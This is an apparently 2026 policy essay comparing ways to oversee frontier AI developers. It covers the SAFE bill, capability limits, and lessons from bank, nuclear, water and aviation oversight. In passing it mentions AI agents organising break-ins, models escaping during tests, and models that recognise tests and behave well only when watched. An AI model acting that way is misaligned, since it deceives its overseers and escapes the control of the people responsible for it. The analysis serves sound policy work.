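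SAFE goes further than any of these proposals in one respect. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop a model. The centre could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Officials could therefore demand more than the single human approval that might satisfy California's proposed cap.

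A slower pace would give testers and regulators time to examine one model before its successor arrived, but it is hard to choose what to limit. Computing power is the easiest input to measure, but developers can do more with the same amount as methods improve. If the government held a company's computing power constant for a year while the company's AI-assisted researchers found ways to get four times as much out of each calculation, the company could train a model that would have needed four times the computing power a year earlier, without breaking the limit.

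Limiting capability directly would avoid this problem but requires an agreed way to measure it. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

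Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability the model gave to each piece before seeing it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity 4. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit would set a minimum score that developers could go below only if they showed better safeguards.

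Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it with little computation, and in the past models that predicted text better have usually been better at other things. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes current models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

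Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable, and would have a new reason to use reinforcement learning, which is harder to control. Kaplan did not reject the idea of a shared measure, and he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI.

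A limit based on several measures would be harder to game. It might combine perplexity, results on long tasks such as the institute's cyber ranges, and the share of a company's computing power that goes to automated research. Companies would still try to stay just under each threshold, so evaluators would need to change the tests regularly.

A law would also solve a problem that OpenAI's proposal leaves unsolved. Under a voluntary agreement, each company has to trust its rivals to keep to the limit, and companies that jointly agree to hold back a product may violate antitrust law. A legal limit would bind every American developer at once, but it would not bind developers in China, so a long pause could use up the American lead unless other governments adopted similar limits.

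### SAFE's eighteen-month wait

The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, those measures would start on September 1, 2028. Hashim and colleagues reported in November that some people expected that AI could train a more powerful successor on its own as early as the summer of 2027. If those people are right, the bill's limits on capability growth would start more than a year too late.

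Some delay is reasonable, because the government would have to recruit evaluators, write standards and give companies time to comply. But the secretary would have the power to stop a model long before the government had evaluators who could judge which models warranted it. Until then, the secretary would depend on voluntary reviews, state reports, whistleblowers and the press. Incident reporting needs much less preparation than full safety standards, so Congress could require it sooner.

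None of the bills is likely to pass quickly. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks after the November election. A rival Senate bill from Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar appeared far from a deal.

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control the next one, but President Trump could veto what they pass, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Sponsors who want a law before 2029 will need either his signature or the support of many more Republicans like Maloy.

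## Oversight in banking, nuclear power and drinking water

The SAFE AI Act proposes putting government evaluators inside AI companies. This would be new for AI, but American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have worked inside private companies for decades. Water suppliers have had to send customers yearly quality reports since the late 1990s. Each industry keeps different facts secret, and each has a record long enough to include failures.

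| | Who checks | What the public can read | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Government examiners | Company accounts and formal enforcement orders, but not examiners' findings or ratings | Bank regulators |
| Nuclear plants | Government inspectors and an industry body | Government inspection reports, but not the industry body's grades | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Drinking water | Suppliers, under government rules | Test results and violations | State and federal regulators |

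### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open warnings

At the largest American banks, examiners work on site all year. They can read internal records, question staff and require the bank to fix problems they find. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to these examiners, although METR cannot require the company to do anything. Examiners' findings are secret, and federal rules prohibit banks from publishing them.

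This secrecy exists mainly because bad news can destroy a bank. Banks lend or invest most of their deposits, so even a sound one cannot repay every customer at once. If the government announced that a bank was weak, customers might rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure they feared. In a letter to the bank regulators, Senator Bill Hagerty (2026) adds that confidentiality helps banks and examiners speak candidly.

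Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had invested much of its money in long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Regulators closed the bank on March 10. The failure cost the government's deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's review quoted by beSpacific.

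The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervised the bank together with California, published a review seven weeks later. Federal Reserve (2023) reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, triple the average for similar banks. The Fed also released more than two dozen normally secret documents, which let outsiders follow what its supervisors had known:

| Date | What supervisors did |
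|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, strong |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about how it managed liquidity |
| May 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered its overall rating to "less than satisfactory" and began planning an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding about how it modelled interest-rate risk |
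| December 2022 | Warned senior Fed officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | Still had the enforcement agreement in draft when the bank failed |

All six liquidity findings that supervisors issued to Silicon Valley Bank in November 2021 were still open sixteen months later. The August 2022 downgrade was also milder than it looks, because supervisors still gave "satisfactory" ratings for liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the two risks that caused the bank to fail.

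One explanation is that supervisors focused closely on the wrong risks. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness described them as assertive but preoccupied with processes. The Federal Reserve's list of open findings partly supports this, since 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity and only one concerned interest-rate risk. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) points out that since 2019 supervisors had issued 54 findings but had never ordered the bank to change its securities holdings. But the liquidity findings did concern the right risk, so misplaced attention cannot explain why supervisors let them stay open.

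Investigators disagree about the cause of that delay. The 2023 review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, attributed the delay partly to a 2018 law and the looser supervision that followed. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required either. In late 2021, supervisors considered a harsher rating but decided they could not yet justify it, partly because a previous team had judged the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.

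Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, hired an outside firm, Starling, to look again. Its first findings, in September 2026, cleared the 2018 changes. They blamed a long-standing fear of acting without certainty, and confusion over who had authority to decide. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, notes that these findings reassessed three earlier government reviews. A second report in November drew on interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed, according to McMurray, in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*

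Neither investigation was fully independent. Fed employees wrote the 2023 review of the Fed. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained that Starling had a conflict of interest because Randal Quarles, who ran Fed supervision when it loosened its approach, had chaired another of the firm's reports. The two explanations could both be true, since pressure to prove a case would most affect people who already feared being wrong. Both investigations found that supervisors knew of serious weaknesses and acted too slowly.

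Publishing the warnings might not have saved the bank. Its public accounts already showed large paper losses on its securities, and most depositors ignored them until March 2023. A warning published in 2021 might only have started the run earlier, though an earlier run might have cost less because interest rates had not yet risen.

Secrecy protected the supervisors from criticism. Congress and the press could not ask why six liquidity findings had stayed open for a year, because they did not know the findings existed. The Fed's internal check did not make up for the lack of outside scrutiny, since its Washington staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. The Fed now sends senior officials a monthly report on unresolved concerns, which should make delays harder to overlook, but the Fed is still reviewing its own supervision.

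Secrecy can hide misuse of power as well as neglect. Hagerty describes letters in which another regulator, the FDIC, told banks to "pause" or refrain from offering cryptocurrency services. Because the letters counted as confidential supervisory information, the banks could not publish or easily challenge them. He wants to let banks show such material to members of Congress in confidence. A similar right could help AI companies if officials informally told them to hold back a model.

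The Fed can also drop warnings in secret. Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026) reported in February that the Fed planned to drop some of the warnings it had sent to banks. The plan may be sensible, since Bowman has argued in a Federal Reserve speech that "more findings do not equal better supervision", but outsiders cannot compare the warnings the Fed keeps with the ones it drops. They can read some of its methods, because the Fed began publishing its staff manuals for supervising the largest banks in December 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026). The White House has not published as much about how it reviews AI models.

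### Nuclear power's two inspectorates

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear plants came under two kinds of inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, stations inspectors at every plant and publishes their reports. It can fine a plant's owner or order a reactor to shut down. The owners also set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes specialists from other plants. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 but does not publish the grades.

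Secrecy makes it easier for engineers to admit problems to INPO's teams. INPO cannot shut down a reactor, but it tells the industry's chief executives how one another's plants have performed, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that companies accepted this because they believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

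Peer pressure within an industry has sometimes needed government backing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had the standing in the industry to fault the executives as well as the operators, then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate. The company's top two executives soon left.

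The NRC also depends on INPO. It accepts training programmes accredited through INPO instead of approving each one itself, and its inspectors can check INPO's evaluations for problems they have missed. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on safety events from the public, partly because INPO had provided them voluntarily and might stop if they were released.

Safety improved a great deal under this arrangement. A typical American reactor had more than seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Each shutdown means something has gone wrong, so the drop is useful evidence of better safety. But every plant owner joined INPO, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. New government rules, better equipment and the high cost of an idle reactor probably helped too.

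American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without a meltdown, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true risk were one meltdown in every 1,333 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 4,000. With some 95 reactors running, that risk would mean a meltdown about every 14 years. Regulators therefore have to study smaller failures to learn whether the risk of a large one is falling.

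The most alarming of these since Three Mile Island was discovered in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only 6.35 mm of stainless steel remained where 165 mm of carbon steel normally protected the vessel. The remaining layer was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

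The NRC had inspectors on site and had considered ordering the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait until February 2002. *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative office, found that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass on what they knew. The booklet *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reproduces photographs of acid deposits around the lid from 2000, two years before anyone found the cavity.

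The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the GAO's report lacked balance. The agency had some grounds for putting part of the blame on the company, because FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency. But the NRC had a chance to discover the truth itself, because the photographs existed and its inspectors were at the plant.

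Neither the NRC's public inspection reports nor INPO's private evaluations stopped the corrosion. An inspection report can include only what an inspector notices and thinks worth reporting. Openness was more useful afterwards, when other plants could learn what to look for, Congress's investigators could criticise the NRC, and an NRC task force recommended changes for both the agency and the industry.

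### Drinking water and the effect of telling customers

The best evidence on disclosure comes from drinking water. A 1996 federal law required community water suppliers to send customers a yearly report listing the contaminants they had found and any violations of water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, covering several years before and after the reports began.

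Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the reports directly to customers. Smaller suppliers could use weaker methods, such as a newspaper notice, so they served as the comparison group. The researchers compared the change in violations at the larger suppliers with the change at the smaller ones, so a wet year or a new state policy that affected both groups equally would not distort the result.

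Bennear and Olmstead estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations at larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. The smaller suppliers also had to disclose, so the full effect of disclosure may have been larger. But large suppliers might have improved faster anyway, for example because they could afford better equipment.

Recorded violations can fall without the water getting cleaner. *Sampling Out* (2009) found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples to avoid violating a rule on bacteria. A larger supplier broke that rule if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. With three positive results from 40 samples, for example, its rate was 7.5%. If it then took 20 more samples and all were clean, the rate fell to exactly 5% and the violation disappeared, though the water was the same. An AI developer that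 reruns a safety test until the average looks acceptable would be doing something similar.

Households usually cannot switch water suppliers, so the improvement probably came from complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment rather than lost sales. The reports reached the people who drank the water, but the likely victims of an AI catastrophe may never have used the model or read its system card.

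Disclosure was also only one part of the system. The government had already set legal limits for contaminants and required suppliers to test for them, and Massachusetts required every report to define terms such as the maximum permitted level. The state also checked the reports. *Three Franklin County Public Water Systems Are Penalized For Faulty Consumer Confidence Reports* describes penalties for a condominium, a nursing home and another small supplier whose reports contained significant errors. SB 53 requires AI developers to publish information but sets no common tests or limits, so the Massachusetts results are weak evidence of what it will achieve by itself.

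### Near-miss reports in aviation

Publication can discourage people from admitting mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone, and aviation has a partial solution. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake weeks earlier, but United's warning to its own pilots had not reached TWA. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses. It removes names, publishes the lessons and has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, but it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals cannot show how often a mistake happens. A similar system for AI could have circulated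 news of OpenAI's first improvised message boards in May 2026, before agents used them to organise a break-in.

### What carries over to AI

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had far more power than any outsider now has inside an AI company, and the bank still failed. Access and legal authority are not enough if supervisors can always put off acting on a finding until they have more evidence. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for each serious finding and naming the official who must act when it passes. The official would sometimes be wrong and delay a useful model, but a supervisor who waits for certainty may not have it until after a disaster.

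INPO would be hard for AI companies to copy, though its combination of expert inspectors and confidentiality makes it an attractive model. In 1979 most power companies served separate territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning much that would help take its customers. AI developers compete directly, and an engineer inspecting a rival could learn how to build a better model. Independent evaluators avoid that problem but lack the peer pressure that made INPO effective. The September accord's auditors also have no counterpart to the NRC, which could act when the owners of Peach Bottom did not.

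Anonymity is also difficult because there are so few AI developers. NASA can remove an airline's name from a report, and many airlines could still fit the description. If a report described an escape by a model with unusual hacking ability, most specialists could guess which of five or six companies had trained it. Developers might then report less, unless the law required them to report or protected those who reported promptly from penalties.

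AI also has no settled measure of safety, so the lessons from drinking water, like those from Gujarat's pollution audits, apply to it less well. Regulators can still measure some things, such as how many known security flaws remain unfixed and for how long. But a count can mislead, as the bank's 54 findings did, if most of the problems counted are less serious ones.

Supervisors can also fall behind the companies they oversee. Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, but its supervisors did not issue their first ratings under the stricter rules for large banks until August 2022. AI models change faster, as results on the British institute's cyber ranges between April and November 2026 showed. If a supervisory finding went unresolved for sixteen months, several generations of models could appear in that time.

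The older industries mostly learned from small failures, such as contaminated samples, unplanned shutdowns and near collisions. AI hacking has produced some failures of this kind, as the summer's break-ins exposed weak controls without injuring anyone. Other dangers may give no such warning. A model that behaved well until it could escape permanently would cause no earlier incidents, and the first successful use of a model to design a pathogen could itself be catastrophic. Overseers would have to act on these risks before anyone was harmed, using evidence of what a model can do.

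## How the designs compare

To prevent harm, an overseer has to learn of a danger, recognise it and have some way to stop it. Oversight can fail in seven ways. The company may not know about the danger, may hide it, or may know and continue because a rival is close behind. The overseer may miss the danger, keep quiet about it, or use its powers for other purposes. Someone may also publish a finding that helps an attacker.

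The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each design guards against each failure. "On paper" means there is no public record yet of anyone using the power.

| What can go wrong | California (SB 53) | European Union | White House reviews | British institute | Evaluators inside companies | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company does not know | Weak: designs its own tests | Partial: Code calls for outside tests | Partial: hacking only | Strong for hacking, weaker elsewhere | Partial: company agrees the scope | Strong on paper: tests before internal use |
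| Company conceals | Partial: lying is illegal but hard to detect | Strong on paper: officials can demand an employee's access | Weak: relies on cooperation | Weak: relies on cooperation | Partial: evaluators see some internal records | Strong on paper: government staff inside |
| Company races ahead | Weak: fines up to $1 million | Partial: can stop sales, not training | Partial: informal pressure | Weak: cannot give orders | Weak: cannot give orders | Strong on paper, mostly after 18 months |
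| Overseer misses it | Partial: many readers, few details | Partial: full reports, small staff | Unknown: secret tests | Partial: outsiders can check its methods | Partial: small teams | Unknown: no staff yet |
| Overseer stays silent | Strong for frameworks, weak for incidents | Weak: reports stay confidential | Weak: publishes no results | Strong so far | Partial: company can redact | Unclear |
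| Overseer abuses its power | Strong: few powers to abuse | Partial: company gets a hearing | Weak: secret threshold | Strong: no powers over companies | Strong: no powers over companies | Partial: sponsors promise due process |
| Finding helps an attacker | Strong: company can redact | Strong: officials keep the details | Strong: classified tests | Partial: withholds some details | Strong: company can redact | Unclear |

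The third and fifth rows matter most, because no design does well in both. California and the British institute tell the public a good deal but can do little to slow a company racing its competitors. The European Commission can take a model off the market, and SAFE would let the US government block one, but if either did nothing, outsiders might never learn why. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the same power and secrecy, and they left serious warnings unresolved for sixteen months.

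The White House reviews protect poorly against both silence and abuse, and each makes the other worse because nobody can challenge a decision they cannot see. In June, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model like Mythos. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows that officials do not always refuse, but outsiders still don't know what a company must do to get approval. The Hoover Institution notes that the June order was scaled back from a draft that Trump withdrew because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI. Companies then faced government restrictions anyway.

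Companies' ignorance of their own incidents may be a bigger problem than concealment, though concealment gets more attention. OpenAI may have had no record of the Medicare break-in for much of the time before it told Australia. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reporting duties protect regulators from "unknown unknowns", provided that the law defines a serious incident broadly enough. But a company cannot report an incident it does not know about, and only testing, monitoring and searches of old records can uncover such incidents.

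The last row decides less than the debate over secrecy suggests. Even with the cryptography findings, officials could warn people without revealing the methods.

### Why three checks can be worth less than they seem

Combining designs could fill some of the gaps, depending on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose an auditor, a testing institute and a regulator each look for the same danger in a model, and miss it with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of the time.

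Now suppose that all three rely on a report by the company, and that the report omits the danger one time in five. None of them can find the danger in those cases, but the checks work as before in the rest. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 24.8%, about four times the earlier 6%, even though each checker is as careful as before.

Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. The three checks that share a report find the danger 75.2% of the time. If someone acts on only half of those detections, the danger is dealt with 37.6% of the time.

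| Arrangement | All checks miss the danger | Dealt with, acting on half of detections | Dealt with, acting on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 6% | 47% | 84.6% |
| Three checks sharing a report | 24.8% | 37.6% | 67.7% |
| The same, plus a perfect fourth check that reads the same report | 20% | 40% | 72% |
| Three checks, the weakest of which has its own source | 14.8% | 42.6% | 76.7% |

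Giving the weakest existing check its own source of information helps more than adding a flawless fourth check. Power to act on what the checks detect makes a bigger difference than either. If only half of detections lead to action, even perfect detection would deal with the danger only half the time.

Although the numbers are invented, this kind of dependence occurs in practice. METR began its study of the Hugging Face break-in with records that OpenAI had selected, and a second reviewer using the same records would have lacked the same information. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, arguing that the duties form a sequence in which some steps rely on others, even though they look like a list of separate duties.

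Checks based on separate documents aren't necessarily independent either. A model that can recognise tests and behave well in them may fool an auditor, an institute and a regulator alike. Evaluators who use the same AI model to read their records may all repeat its mistakes. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, a weakness that all evaluators share.

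More checks also bring more false alarms. Suppose that 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and that each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of safe models, independently of the others. At least one check would then flag about 140 of the 980 safe models, while the checks that share a report would catch about 15 of the dangerous ones. Only roughly one in ten flagged models would be dangerous, so officials could understandably hesitate to act, and half of the detections come to nothing because of such hesitation. A short, automatic delay while a second team repeats the test would be much less disruptive than banning every model that sets off an alarm.

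### Do public and confidential oversight help each other?

One reason to combine public disclosure with confidential oversight is that confidential oversight can reveal gaps in what companies tell the public. In 2026, METR found gaps in Anthropic's public statements using the company's private risk report, and California found gaps in OpenAI's through a subpoena. The year's events give weaker evidence for another argument for combining them, that public disclosure acts as a check on confidential oversight.

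Outsiders learn very little about a company's overseers from what the company publishes. Congress could not have learned of delays by Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors from the bank's published accounts, for example. To check an overseer, the public needs information about the overseer's own work. The EU's AI Office could publish how many incident reports it has received, how many serious findings remain open and how old the oldest one is, without naming a company or describing a flaw. If the number of findings open for more than a year kept rising, members of the European Parliament could ask the Office why.

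A second, opposing claim is that heavy publicity makes companies record and share less. Charnock and colleagues think developers will be less averse to scrutiny, and the reviews more open, if outside reviewers promise confidentiality. The nuclear industry's private inspections, NASA's near-miss reports and METR's caution in writing about OpenAI support their view.

But Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most scrutinised developers, gave METR access again after it had published unwelcome findings about them. Both companies badly needed to be believed, so a developer under less pressure might react differently. The effect of publicity on record-keeping is even harder to judge, because outsiders cannot count records that a company never made. A law can at least require companies to keep test logs, whatever happens to the logs later.

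Much of the harm from publicity comes from publishing the total number of incidents without the number of test runs searched. Suppose one company searches 10 million test runs and finds 80 escapes, while another searches 100,000 and finds four. If both publish only the totals, the first looks twenty times worse, even though it found eight escapes per million runs and the second found 40. Publishing the number of runs as well would keep a company from looking careless because it searched thoroughly, although companies would also have to agree on what counts as a run and how hard the tests should be.

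### The main positions

People who disagree about oversight often fear different failures. David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, fears the regulator and the companies that would shape its rules. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that when the two companies were calling for slower development in September, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, also warned that safety rules promoted by the biggest developers could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

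Liability works poorly for catastrophes, because it pays out after the harm and no company could pay for the largest ones. Sacks can reply that the risk is too small to justify more. In *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, White quotes him calling talk of human extinction a "hoax". Someone who accepted only the more limited danger of cyberattacks could make liability stricter instead of licensing models. Liability in the EU becomes stricter on December 9, when rules that let victims of defective products claim without proving carelessness begin to cover standalone software. Stricter liability would help a company whose systems an AI agent had damaged, but not the victims of a disaster that bankrupted the developer. Lonsdale's worry about large firms is a good reason to exempt small ones and to publish the rules, since the White House's unpublished framework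 favours incumbents more than a public law would.

Those who favor starting with disclosure worry more about bad rules made in ignorance. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for government bodies to check. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute agrees that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to gather information, protect whistleblowers and learn to test models now, but hold off on heavier regulation until the need is clear. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost, rather than developers.

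Evidence does not automatically lead to rules. The summer's break-ins supplied plenty of evidence, but Congress had still passed no frontier AI law by early December. ARI and its allies argued in their September letter that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Winter and Bullock can answer that a government with no testers or information would write bad standards and could not enforce them. They would also give regulators flexible powers in advance, which makes their position closer to ARI's than the labels make it seem. The two sides would disagree even less if a disclosure law specified which evidence would trigger which restriction, so that legislators did not have to start again after each incident.

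Ball still prefers government-licensed private auditors to a government agency. He now adds that they could perhaps use AI to audit continuously, and that foreign governments might trust them more than an arm of the US government. He would have the auditors examine the whole company, because models change constantly and much of the danger comes from how a company uses its models internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public transparency cannot replace this work, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation.

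An auditor that only checks whether a company follows its own safety framework may certify a bad framework. Ball accepts this criticism but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the developers' frameworks are the best available start, and that auditors would learn enough to improve on them. He has since joined OpenAI, which gives him an interest in the argument. Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock, Winter's co-author, as predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Licensing would help if the licensing agency rechecked some of the auditors' work, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Rechecking would also require government experts, but fewer than if officials did every audit themselves.

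Common Cause and Consumer Reports joined ARI in asking for binding standards, and the sponsors of SAFE and MONITOR would add the power to block a release. Their best argument is that a company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that does not, whereas a rule that binds every developer removes much of that disadvantage. Some Republicans may be open to such a rule. White cites a September report that Senator Ted Cruz was negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that could require government approval for certain models.

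Officials with a veto but no good standard may block safe models, or use the veto against companies they dislike. The best reply is that the administration already restricts models without a published standard, so a licensing law could restrain officials as well as developers. Courts can also help. Under Anthropic's draft, Hashim explains, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model, and the judge would have to weigh the order's potential harm to the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. An emergency order that took effect at once and lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within, say, two weeks would guard against abuse without leaving a dangerous model in use during the hearing.

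People who mainly fear the state see openness as the safeguard. Ball thinks bad futures are much more likely if only a few powerful groups, including the federal government, can use the best models. Daniel Kokotajlo and the researchers who studied AI-enabled coups also worry about developers' leaders. Even OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that representative government should decide how society manages these risks, with public accountability and independent oversight.

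Openness can also help criminals and hostile states. Governments can still publish their rules and decisions, because voters, courts and legislators can judge these without seeing the details of an attack. Ball's case for wide access to the models themselves is harder to defend. He argues that the economy and people defending against attacks benefit only when access is broad, and that safeguards improve through use by real customers. But the better a model is at attacking, the more damage it can do while its developer is still learning from customers how to improve the safeguards.

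Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that all these designs are inadequate and that development should stop. In *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), they and their co-authors expect that building superintelligence with anything like today's understanding would lead to human extinction. If they are right, no audit can make superintelligence safe, because neither the developer nor the auditor knows how to. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) add that OpenAI disclosed its agents' misbehaviour late and incompletely. METR's review of Anthropic gives their view some support. It found the risk low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, and those abilities are growing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence and a pause in the most advanced development.

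At the summit White covered, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles AI bills, said it would be "extremely naive" to limit American companies and expect China to follow. Irving (2026) offers a partial reply in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. One developer could stop training more capable models, move its researchers to safety and products, and resume if others did not pause too. This would limit how far it fell behind if others ignored it, though a few months could still matter in a close race. Rivals, and governments under any treaty, would also want proof that the developer had stopped. They would need inspectors with access to training records and computing logs, so even a halt depends on much of the oversight that its supporters consider inadequate while development continues.
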